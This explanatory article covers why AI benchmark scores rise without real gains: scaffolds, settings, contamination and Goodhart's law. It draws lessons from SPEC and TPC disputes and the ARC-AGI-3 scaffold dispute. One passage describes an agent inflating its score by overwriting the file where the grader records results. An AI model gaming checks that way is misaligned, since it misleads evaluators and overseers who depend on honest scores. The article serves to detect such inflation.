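# When to retire a benchmark whose scores can be raised by tuning or scaffolding

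## What a benchmark score measures and how it can be inflated

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of a set of tasks, a rule for marking the answers, and usually a single score for comparing systems. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, researchers use them to judge how fast the field is moving, and regulators have started to ask for them. Scores on most benchmarks rise over time, sometimes because systems have become better at the kind of work the test represents, and sometimes because a developer has adjusted a system, or the software around it, to do well on that one test. A benchmark's maintainers need to know which has happened before they decide whether to keep the test, fix it or retire it (announce that its scores should no longer be used for a stated purpose).

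### From tasks to a claim

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a system receives a project's code and a report of a problem, and must write a patch (a change to the code) that solves it. The grader is a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The share of tasks solved is the headline metric, the single number people use to rank and quote results.

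A benchmark score implies a claim about a model's ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". The problems are a sample from a far larger set, and the score matters for what it suggests about the rest.

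A benchmark's sample of questions can mislead even if everyone involved acts in good faith. The AIME, a mathematics competition that many AI developers reuse as a test, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers. Of the benchmark articles they reviewed, only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

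METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether maintainers would accept code that passes SWE-bench Verified's unit tests. It paid four active maintainers of three of the projects, together covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, to review patches from five AI models. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many of the passing patches, so passing the tests does not show that code is good enough to merge (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project). The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and later systems may have narrowed the gap between passing the tests and writing code that maintainers would accept.

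### The scaffold, the settings and the budget

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To fix a bug in a real project, it needs software that shows it the relevant files, runs its commands, records what it has tried and determines when to stop. This software is called the scaffold, though many authors call it a harness. It consists of the prompts, memory, tools and retry rules around a model during a test. Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an "agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

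The scaffold can have a large effect on a benchmark score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which only the scaffold changed. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models on the standardised scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

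Zhang and colleagues write the score as B(M, H), a function of model M and harness H, and split the variation in scores into three parts:

Var(B) = variance from the model + variance from the scaffold + interaction between the two

They hold that on long tasks, with models of comparable strength, the scaffold and its interaction with the model together account for more of the variation in scores than the model does. The restriction to comparable models partly explains this, since models chosen for similar strength will vary little in score. But the figures do support the narrower conclusion that a lead of a few points between two systems with different scaffolds does not show which model is better.

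A neutral scaffold is hard to find because the same scaffold can affect models differently. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a small experiment that ran three models under four scaffolds and changed nothing else. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 under one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under another and came last under a third. The two Claude models were only one task apart under three of the four scaffolds, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance.

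Settings are choices about how the model runs, such as how random its output is, how long it reasons before answering, and which programming interface connects it to the test. They may hardly matter on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance can produce on a test this short. The effect can be much bigger on tests with many steps. The developer MiniMax reported that the choice of interface made a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service.

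The budget is the number of attempts and the amount of time, computing power and generated text the system may use. The effect of extra attempts is the easiest to calculate. If an agent solves a task half the time, and each try is independent, its chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The effect of computing power is less obvious. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical command-line tasks, under six limits on computing resources. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and the change in score was within the noise. Beyond that point, agents began to solve tasks that had been out of reach, for example by installing large software packages. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with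 the tightest one.

### Four histories behind the same gain

A hypothetical coding benchmark contains 200 bugs and grades fixes with hidden unit tests. One system fixes 80 of the bugs, or 40%. Six months later, its successor fixes 100, or 50%. That ten-point gain could have come about in at least four ways.

The developer may have trained a stronger model that reasons better about code it has never seen. Such a model would show about the same improvement on 200 new bugs. Most leaderboard readers assume that a higher score reflects this kind of greater ability.

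A score can also rise without any change to the model, because the developer has found a better way to draw out what it could already do. For example, a new scaffold might instruct the model to reproduce each bug before attempting a fix and to run the project's own tests before submitting. These habits would help with nearly any codebase. Researchers use the term elicitation for efforts to get a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

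In the third history, an engineer goes through the failures, notices that 60 of the 200 bugs come from one web framework, and adds several pages of notes on that framework to the prompt. This is test-specific tuning, meaning any change to a model or scaffold made to raise the score on one benchmark, whether or not it helps elsewhere. The notes would help with other bugs in the same framework but not with bugs in a payroll system.

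The last possibility is a defect in the test. The projects may have published the real fixes years ago, and the model may be recalling 20 patches from its training data that it could not have worked out. This exposure to test problems or answers during training is called contamination. Or the agent may have turned 20 failures into passes by overwriting the file in which the grader records its results. Epoch AI warns that agents with web access sometimes find the original dataset online, and that faulty test environments sometimes let agents fool the grader. Answers can also leak through the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* relays a report that an official tau-bench scaffold included worked examples that overlapped the test set.

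A model can reach the same 50% score through contamination, a grader that accepts wrong answers, test-specific tuning, or greater ability. Score inflation is the part of the gain that would not carry over to new tasks of the kind the benchmark represents. It is likely to be nearly all of the gain when the cause is contamination or a faulty grader, and very little when the cause is greater ability. With test-specific tuning, it could be almost any amount.

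Scores can be inflated unintentionally. A team that tries thirty prompts and keeps the best scorer has slightly fitted its system to the test, even if no answers leaked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting, in which each look at the score passes some information about the test into the next design decision.

Tuning an agent to a benchmark is not in itself cheating, because the changes may also help with other tasks. If a team builds a memory feature because its agent loses track of one benchmark's long tasks, the feature may also help with customers' long tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes this defence of two memory settings that the company already used in its products. Other tuning does not carry over to new tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports an experiment on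 Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which researchers let automatic optimisers improve an agent on one set of tasks and then introduced a second set. One optimiser, GEPA, produced strong gains on the first set but weak or negative transfer to the second. Motive is a poor guide to whether a score is inflated, since the engineer could have had the same motive in both cases.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law gives a general reason to expect trouble when a benchmark score becomes a target. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", reached a wide audience through *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities.

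The invented coding test shows how the law works. While nobody is aiming at the test, the systems that fix its 200 bugs are mostly those that are good at fixing bugs, because there is no other common way to get a high score. Once a high score brings customers and headlines, developers have a reason to look for easier ways to get one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes two relevant mechanisms. First, score and ability never match perfectly, so picking the top scorer partly selects for luck or a good fit with the test. Second, hard optimisation produces systems unlike the earlier ones, and for these the old link between score and ability may no longer hold.

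It is a tendency, though, and its strength varies. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is a discrepancy. For a benchmark, M is the score, G is ability and ξ is whatever else affects the score. They then examine how G changes among cases where M exceeds a threshold m, as m rises.

Suppose first that G and ξ both follow bell curves and that G varies more than ξ. Expected ability above the bar then grows roughly as

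E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of ability, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, about four fifths of each extra point at the top is real. Yet the correlation between score and ability within that top group shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. The benchmark still picks out strong systems but no longer puts them in a reliable order.

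The outcome changes if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are rare but not negligible. In the worked example, where large discrepancies also tend to go with low values of the goal, the expected value of the goal falls towards zero as the required score rises. A prompt tweak that adds two points resembles the bell-curve case. A leaked answer key is closer to the heavy-tailed case because it can put a weak system at the top of the rankings. Real scores stop at 100%, so the mathematics is only a guide to which defects to worry about.

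### Inflation and saturation

Saturation, a separate problem, occurs when the best systems all score too near a benchmark's ceiling for it to separate them reliably. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) lists saturation and contamination as distinct grounds for withdrawing a test, and either can occur without the other. A system that scores 40% on the invented test but would solve only 25% of fresh bugs has an inflated score that is still well below the ceiling. If another system scores 99% and would also solve 99% of fresh bugs, its score is not inflated, but the test is useless for ranking it against its rivals.

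The ceiling may also be below 100%. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects. A system with perfect knowledge of every subject might therefore score about 94%, depending on its luck with the faulty questions. A score far above that would be reason to suspect that the system had been exposed to the answer key.

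Saturated scores and leaked tasks need different remedies. Harder tasks give scores room to rise again, but they do not prevent another leak. A private set of fresh tasks removes the benefit of a leak, but a model that scored 99% without the leak would still score 99%.

### Responses, and the stakes for safety

Maintainers have several options short of retirement, and the right one depends on which fault they find:

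- Label: keep the benchmark and publish a warning beside its scores, as Epoch AI does by marking SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".
- Split: report separate rankings, for instance one for a common scaffold and one for developers' own.
- Repair: correct or remove faulty tasks and graders, and issue the result as a new version.
- Replace: move to a new set of tasks that stands for the same ability.
- Retire: announce that people should stop using the benchmark for a stated purpose.

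When a score only decides a place on a leaderboard, a mistake means lost prestige or a badly chosen product. Mistakes are much more serious when the score helps decide whether a model is safe to release. San Joaquin and colleagues note that risk assessors already use benchmarks as indicators of dangerous capabilities, and that the European Union's AI Act is among the laws that call for such testing. It then matters whether the score is too low or too high. Suppose a test measures whether a model can break into computer networks, and the evaluators use a weak scaffold. The low score gives them false reassurance, and more tuning would have made the result more trustworthy. Now suppose the test measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, and the developer has trained it on very similar requests. The high score is also reassuring, but the tuning has made it unreliable.

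## Deciding which optimisations are legitimate: rules from processor and database benchmarks

Companies that sell processors and databases disputed each other's test scores long before AI developers did. Two industry bodies have kept good records of these disputes. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) has released tests of processor speed since 1989, and the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), founded in 1988, does the same for database systems. Many of their members are rival vendors, who have a reason to tune their products to the tests and to complain when others do.

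SPEC distributes its processor tests as source code, which the tester has to translate into machine instructions with a compiler. The score therefore reflects both the compiler and the processor, much as an agent's score reflects both its scaffold and its model. An optimisation here is a change the compiler makes so that a program runs faster and still gives the right answer. Most optimisations help many programs, but a vendor can also benefit from one that helps only a single program, if that program is in the test.

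### The speed-up that ended matrix300

SPEC's first suite contained ten programs. For each one, SPEC divided the time an old reference computer took by the time the tested machine took. The headline metric, the SPECmark, was the geometric mean of the ten ratios, which is the tenth root of their product.

One of the ten, matrix300, did almost nothing but multiply large matrices, which are grids of numbers. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, it spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code. SPEC had included it to put a load on the computer's memory. Main memory is slow, so processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small and much faster store. A program that multiplies two large matrices in the obvious order uses each number many times, but the cache has often discarded the number before its next use.

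KAP, a preprocessor from Kuck & Associates, avoided this problem by rewriting a program's source code before the compiler translated it. The rewritten code divided the matrices into blocks small enough to fit in the cache and worked on one block at a time. This technique, called cache blocking, gave the same answers with far fewer accesses to main memory. Case put the improvement in the matrix300 ratio at a factor of five or more in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (1992).

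The effect on the headline metric follows from the formula. If one of ten ratios becomes five times larger and the others stay the same, then

new SPECmark / old SPECmark = 5^(1/10) ≈ 1.17

The score rises by about 17%, although nine of the ten programs run no faster. From December 1991 SPEC also approved a separate score for the six programs that used floating-point arithmetic (calculation with decimal fractions). The same change raises that score by a factor of 5^(1/6), or about 31%.

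*The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* compares two compilers on one IBM workstation. The enhanced compiler made the matrix300 program more than nine times faster and had essentially no effect on eight of the other programs. With it, matrix300 ran about 730 times faster than on the reference computer, while the rest of the suite ran between 30 and 140 times faster. A geometric mean reduces the effect of such an outlier on the overall score. If all ten programs started at 80 times the reference computer's speed and matrix300 rose to 730 times, an ordinary average would rise by 81% and the geometric mean by 25%.

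SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suites. Case described the optimisation, cache blocking, as legitimate, useful in many environments and an important advance in compilers. The problem was that matrix300 carried too much weight in the score, so the SPECmark exaggerated how much cache blocking would help real applications. The program had other weaknesses. It now finished in under six seconds on some machines, and its input numbers were written into the source code, so an aggressive compiler could work out much of the answer in advance.

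SPEC changed the test instead of restricting the technique. Programs in the new suites read their inputs from disk files. The floating-point suite grew to 14 programs, so a fivefold gain on one of them would raise the score by only 12%. Several still multiplied matrices, so the suite still tested the kind of work that matrix300 represented. One IBM workstation's floating-point score was 40% lower on the new suite than on the old, and a Sun machine's was 17% lower. These drops are only a rough guide to how inflated the old scores were, because the suites also differed in other ways.

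### Looking for special treatment in eqntott

Another program, 023.eqntott, lasted one suite longer. It converts Boolean equations, which are statements built from AND, OR and NOT, into truth tables. Weicker (1995), in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*, explained why SPEC left it out of its 1995 suite. The program spent roughly 80% of its time in one small subroutine, a loop that compared two lists of 16-bit numbers item by item. SPEC knew this when it kept the program in 1992, but thought it unlikely that anyone would find an optimisation that made the work trivial.

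Compiler writers found several ways to speed up the loop in eqntott. Some compilers unrolled it, copying its body several times so that other optimisations had more code to work with. This standard technique speeds up most programs with loops. Some added a check that moved straight to the next pair when two items matched. Others fetched two or more items from memory at once, because the processors of the time handled 32 bits as easily as 16. Weicker considered this last change legitimate if the compiler did it correctly, but noted that it helped eqntott far more than most programs.

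SPEC's rules already banned the use of software "designed specifically for any of the SPEC benchmark releases". Proving a violation was harder. An oddly high score on one program is suspicious, and so is machine code that looks as if someone wrote it by hand, but a generally useful optimisation can produce either. Weicker offered two better criteria:

- Does the optimisation produce correct code for all other programs? A transformation aimed too closely at one benchmark may also fire in programs where its assumptions fail, and make them give wrong answers.
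- Does the compiler treat similar programs in a similar way? An investigator can write a program that is almost the benchmark, compile both and compare the machine code. If the near-copy gets only ordinary treatment, the compiler is probably recognising the benchmark itself.

Christopher Glaeser, of the company Nullstone, published near-copies of eqntott for this purpose. Weicker admitted that designing them was "still more of an art".

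SPEC's members disagreed about whether the organisation should rule on individual optimisations, but all agreed that a benchmark should not give vendors an incentive to speed it up far more than other programs. SPEC chose the 1995 programs with this in mind, and reserved the right to drop a compromised program while a suite was still in use. Weicker thought SPEC might have dropped eqntott this way if the 1995 suite had not been nearly ready.

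### Publishing tuned and untuned scores side by side

By 1993 some vendors were choosing different compiler settings for each program in the SPEC suites, which few customers would take the trouble to do for their own software. SPEC responded by introducing two scores, which it still uses. For the "peak" score, the tester may choose settings separately for each program. For the "base" score, all programs in a suite written in the same language must use the same compiler and settings, except for the few settings a program needs to run.

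Base also excludes some riskier methods, such as running the program on practice data and then recompiling it using what the run revealed. It also bars testers from vouching for a property of the program that the compiler has not established itself, which can cause crashes if the tester is wrong. Testers must disclose the base score, but the peak score is optional. SPEC's current rules present base as the speed available to a user who cares about performance but does not want to tune each program. A company that runs one critical application and employs engineers to tune it may learn more from the peak score.

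MLPerf, a set of speed tests that the consortium MLCommons runs for AI hardware and software, has a similar arrangement. In its closed division, entrants run a prescribed model under common rules, so the results mostly reflect hardware and system software. In the open division, they may change the model or how they train it. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, also reports scores under two conditions.

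Separate scores show readers how much the tuning contributed, and the organisers do not have to decide whether each piece of tuning is fair. But even with the same settings for every program, a compiler can automatically apply special optimisations to one of them.

### The Intel ruling

In February 2024 SPEC attached a note to more than 2,600 results it had already published, most of them for servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. The testers had used versions of Intel's compiler from 2022.0 to 2023.0. SPEC ruled that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up xalancbmk, a program that converts documents from one format to another, and that the optimisation was of narrow use.

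Tom's Hardware reported an estimate by the news site Phoronix that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9%. Since xalancbmk is one of ten programs in a geometric mean, a 9% gain would require it to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10). The optimisation was not obvious from the gap between base and peak scores. One flagged result, which SPEC (2023) had published about a year earlier, had a base score of 14.0 and a peak score of 14.3.

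ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a flagged result with one for a newer Intel chip, tested using a later compiler without the optimisation. The newer chip, which had nearly identical cores and a higher clock speed, was faster on nine of the ten programs but markedly slower on xalancbmk. The two servers came from different manufacturers, but that would hardly explain a slowdown on only one program.

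ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reproduces the note in which SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the optimisation and would keep the old ones in its database "for historical reference". SPEC did not recalculate the old results, and the word "invalidates" came from the press. Intel had removed the optimisation from newer compilers by the time of the note, so buyers may have relied on the inflated scores for a year or more.

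The ruling rested on rule 1.4 for the 2017 suites (SPEC, 2020). Under that rule, a performance method must produce correct code and improve speed for a class of programs larger than the suites. The vendor must recommend the method for such a class, and the method must be generally available, documented and supported. SPEC conceded that it was "sometimes hard to draw an exact line" between an optimisation that happens to help a benchmark and one that exclusively targets it. The rule did not specify how large the class had to be, or how much faster the programs in it had to run.

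### A numerical test for a "benchmark special"

SPEC (2026) released the successor suites in May 2026, with 52 benchmarks instead of 43 and much more detailed rules. The rules prohibit any "benchmark special", which SPEC defines as a method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC benchmark that it does not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code.

It counts as proof of a benchmark special if the compiler recognises the benchmark from its name, file path or a similar label, or contains parts of the benchmark's code or data. It also counts if the optimisation method depends on information that could have come only from the benchmark before compilation. Ordinary experiments to find the best compiler settings do not count against a vendor.

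To show that a method is legitimate, someone must demonstrate that it takes effect in at least one independently written, real-world program and makes that program more than 1.75% faster. They must compare the median of ten runs with the method switched on to the median with it switched off. SPEC must be able to inspect the source code and inputs, and nobody may alter a real program to resemble a benchmark.

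If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, the committee considers weaker indicators. Working on very different pieces of code counts in a method's favour, as does acceptance by the developers of a community compiler. Preconditions so specific that a real program would hardly ever meet them count against it.

The numerical test is easy to pass because it requires only some benefit elsewhere, regardless of how it compares with the gain on the benchmark. An optimisation that made one benchmark 2.4 times faster and one other program 2% faster would pass. Cache blocking would pass very easily. The rule should catch methods with no outside use, but it does little about a useful method that happens to help one benchmark enormously. In those cases, SPEC may remove a benchmark, change its workload, require new tests or republish old results under a new metric.

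SPEC also replaces whole suites from time to time, which limits how long any one optimisation can raise scores. Since August 2026, vendors who submit a result from the 2017 suites to SPEC for publication have had to submit one from the 2026 suites with it. SPEC will stop accepting 2017 results on 2 November and, according to its notice, will retire the suites on 17 November. Vendors may still publish 2017 results themselves after that, but SPEC requires them to state plainly that the suites are retired. The paired results may use different compilers and tuning, so they will not give a reliable conversion from old scores to new ones.

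### Oracle's option and the TPC's rule

TPC had banned benchmark specials more than thirty years earlier, after a dispute over its first benchmark, TPC-A, which simulated simple banking transactions. The best TPC-A score rose from 33 to 3,692 transactions per second over the benchmark's life, a factor of 111. Shanley, the council's administrator, doubted in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (1998) that real systems had improved by nearly as much. Shanley attributed part of the rise to better hardware and software and to fixes for faults that the benchmark had exposed. Shanley attributed the rest to the poor tuning of the earliest entries and to vendors learning from one another how to raise their scores.

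In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database software solely to raise its TPC-A results. The software was on sale, as the rules required, but Standish argued that a typical customer would never use the option. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, which did not mention options added only for benchmarks. Shanley thought this reply had some justification.

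The council never decided whether the option was a special. Instead, in September 1993, it passed Clause 0.2, which prohibits products, technologies and prices whose "primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results" and which have no corresponding use in real applications. The clause took effect in June 1994, and by October Oracle had withdrawn all its results rather than test the option against it. SPEC's 2026 test is easier to apply because it measures the effect on other programs, while a purpose is hard to prove from outside a company.

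The council also began to require that a certified auditor approve each result before a vendor could publish it. Shanley credits the auditors with stopping most bad results before publication, though this is an insider's judgement. SPEC has no independent auditors for its processor tests. It assumes the tester is honest, and relies on peer review and on others' ability to reproduce the result. An auditor would have caught a missing disclosure more easily than a transformation inside Intel's compiler.

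### How TPC-D came to measure something else

TPC-D, a benchmark from the mid-1990s, tested decision support, in which managers and analysts ask complex questions of a large business database. The council meant the benchmark's 17 queries to represent ad hoc questions that nobody had anticipated.

Suppose a retailer's database holds a billion sales records, and a query asks for total sales by region and quarter. Ordinarily, the database reads the records and adds them up while the user waits. Database vendors introduced a faster method, which computes the totals while loading the data and stores them in a summary table, known as a materialised view. When the query arrives, the software detects that this table contains the answer and reads a few rows of it. The user's query stays the same, but most of the work is now done when the data is loaded.

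On TPC-D, the running times of several queries fell almost to zero. Nambiar and Poess add in *The Making of TPC-DS* (2006) that this raised the main metric disproportionately. The often-repeated statement that the council found TPC-D "effectively broken" also comes from their paper.

The council's own account at the time was more favourable to the vendors. Shanley (1999), in *TPC Benchmark Status*, reported that everyone who had discussed the technology at the council agreed it was valuable to users, and that TPC-D had helped to bring it about. Precomputed summaries are very useful to a company that runs the same reports every week, but they can't do much for the unforeseen questions that TPC-D was supposed to be about.

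The council decided that it had been trying to represent two kinds of work with one benchmark, and its members voted by the required two-thirds majority to replace it with two. Shanley (1999) explained in the May issue of *TPC Benchmark Status* that TPC-R covered business reports whose general form is known in advance, and allowed summaries that precompute the answers. TPC-H covered ad hoc queries and prohibited such summaries. Both used the same database and metric calculations, but the council told readers not to compare scores between them.

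More than 100 results from the first version of TPC-D remained valid until mid-August 1999. Shanley argued that it was fair to compare them because every vendor had been free to use the new technology under the same rules. That is a good answer to vendors who complain of unequal treatment, but it is less helpful to buyers. A buyer might compare an early result without precomputed answers to a later one with them and conclude that the second system would be much faster on a new question. The council did warn against comparing first-version results with those from the second version, which had more queries.

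The split only half succeeded. TPC-R attracted little interest, and the council withdrew it in January 2006. TPC-H flourished, but Nambiar and Poess observed that its queries were few and known in advance, so engineers could still tune systems for them. The planned successor, TPC-DS, had 99 queries with randomly varied details. It also recombined both kinds of work in one benchmark by allowing elaborate summaries for one part of the database and only basic ones for the other.

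### Three questions for a new optimisation

These disputes repeatedly concern whether an optimisation helps a wider class of programs, whether ordinary users can get it, and whether the test still measures what its designers intended.

| Optimisation | Helps a wider class? | Available to users? | Test still serves its purpose? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache blocking on matrix300 | Yes | Yes | No | SPEC dropped the program |
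| Fetching several items at once in eqntott | Yes, but few programs gain as much | Yes | Poorly | SPEC left the program out of its next suite |
| Intel's treatment of xalancbmk | Hardly, in SPEC's judgement | Yes | Not for results that used it | SPEC flagged the results and refused new ones |
| Oracle's discrete transactions | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | TPC wrote a new rule, and Oracle withdrew its results |
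| Precomputed answers on TPC-D | Yes, for known reports | Yes | No, for ad hoc queries | TPC split the benchmark |

Availability did not settle any of these cases. Requiring it excludes prototypes and private versions that no customer could buy, but a vendor can meet the requirement by shipping an option that nobody needs. A better reason to let a result stand is that the optimisation helps other programs. The benchmark itself has to be judged separately, because it can stop serving its purpose even when every vendor has behaved well.

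Maintainers of an AI benchmark can separate these decisions in the same way. In the invented coding test, they could run the system with and without the engineer's notes on one web framework, using bugs from other projects that use the framework. If the notes help there, they are a real improvement for some users, and the result can stand. The benchmark would still have a problem like that of matrix300, because a single framework supplies 30% of its tasks, but the maintainers could fix that by reducing the framework's share. If the notes help only with the bugs in the test, the maintainers have grounds to reject the result and keep the benchmark as it is.

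## Choosing which scaffold the headline score allows: the ARC-AGI-3 dispute

SPEC's base and peak scores differ in the compiler settings a vendor may use. For an AI agent, the corresponding choice is which scaffold it may use. In 2026, OpenAI and the maintainers of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark disagreed about how much the scaffold should let a model remember. That September, one OpenAI model scored 62.7% under the maintainers' original approach and 99.9% with the memory features OpenAI preferred.

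### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Chollet's 2019 benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules. People need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

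ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and on each turn can press a key, undo the last move or click on a cell. Players are not told the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so they have to find out by experiment what each key does and how to win. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

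The foundation publishes 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models. Because those models run on their developers' servers, the games could leak. Another 55 fully private games are for its annual competition. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, which is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person does much worse. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

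### How the score counts moves

A system earns more for a level if it finishes in fewer moves. For each completed level,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of moves the system made and h is the human baseline, the median number among first-time players who finished that level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* works through a level with a baseline of 10 moves. A system that also takes 10 moves gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. In its own tests of commercial models, the foundation stops a run at five times the human figure to save money, so any level the model completes earns at least 4%.

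A system that finds a shortcut can score at most 115% on a level, according to the methodology page. (The formula in the paper applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow 132%.) Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, a system that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however quickly it plays. The headline score is the average over all games.

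The foundation has revised this formula once, in April 2026. It changed the baseline from the second-best human player to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the old baseline, one person's lucky early choice could set the standard for a level. The foundation estimated that the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

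The ARC-AGI-3 score counts moves in the game but not reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the model. If an agent writes its own copy of the game in code and tries out thousands of plans there, only the moves it finally makes in the real game count. A scaffold that helps an agent think or remember between moves can therefore raise its score a great deal.

### Two kinds of overfitting

A system is overfitted when it has adapted so closely to its practice material that its results there overstate what it can do elsewhere. The foundation had found signs of this in its earlier benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 stores the colours in its grids as numbers. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received only the numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta.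 They concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training and was helping it solve the tasks, but they could not tell how much it helped or whether the developer had intended this.

This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material. It is much weaker evidence that the score was inflated, because the public tasks are free to download and knowing the colour code does not solve a puzzle. But *ARC-AGI-3* describes how training could inflate a score even if nothing leaked from the private set. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. If the private puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, few of them will be new to the model.

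For ARC-AGI-3, the paper distinguishes two kinds of overfitting:

- Task-specific overfitting occurs when someone who knows the public games trains or designs an agent and then tests it on the same games. To show how little such a score means, the foundation released a scaffold that replays human moves and gets 100% on the public set.
- Domain-specific overfitting occurs when someone prepares an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on lookalikes or by writing useful strategies into the scaffold. Such an agent may also do well on the private games without being any better at other work.

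The foundation responded by barring scaffolds from its official leaderboard. Every model would get no tools and the same short prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win". The leaderboard would never include scores on the public games. Scaffold developers could report results on a separate community leaderboard or enter the annual competition, which rewards open-source scaffolds. According to ARC Prize, the competition's first milestone prize in 2026 went to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code.

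Under the paper's policy, a scaffold could affect the official score only if companies built its ideas into their own products, where the models on the leaderboard could use them. The foundation expected this to happen eventually with the best and most general ideas. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This began as an outside technique, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model.

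### What TR87 and BP35 show

The foundation's evidence against scaffolds came from an experiment before the launch. The foundation hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three of the public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. It then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

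*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that the model had no trouble reading the screen or using the controls, since it played TR87 almost as efficiently as a person once it had the right scaffold. That seems right. The paper also concludes that performance on games the scaffold's designers have seen does not carry over to games they have not seen. The example does not support this, because TR87 was not one of the three games the designers had worked on. The Decoder reported the 97.1% as a result on a "known environment", but nothing in the paper indicates that the Duke team knew TR87. If they did not, the scaffold worked on one unseen game and failed on another.

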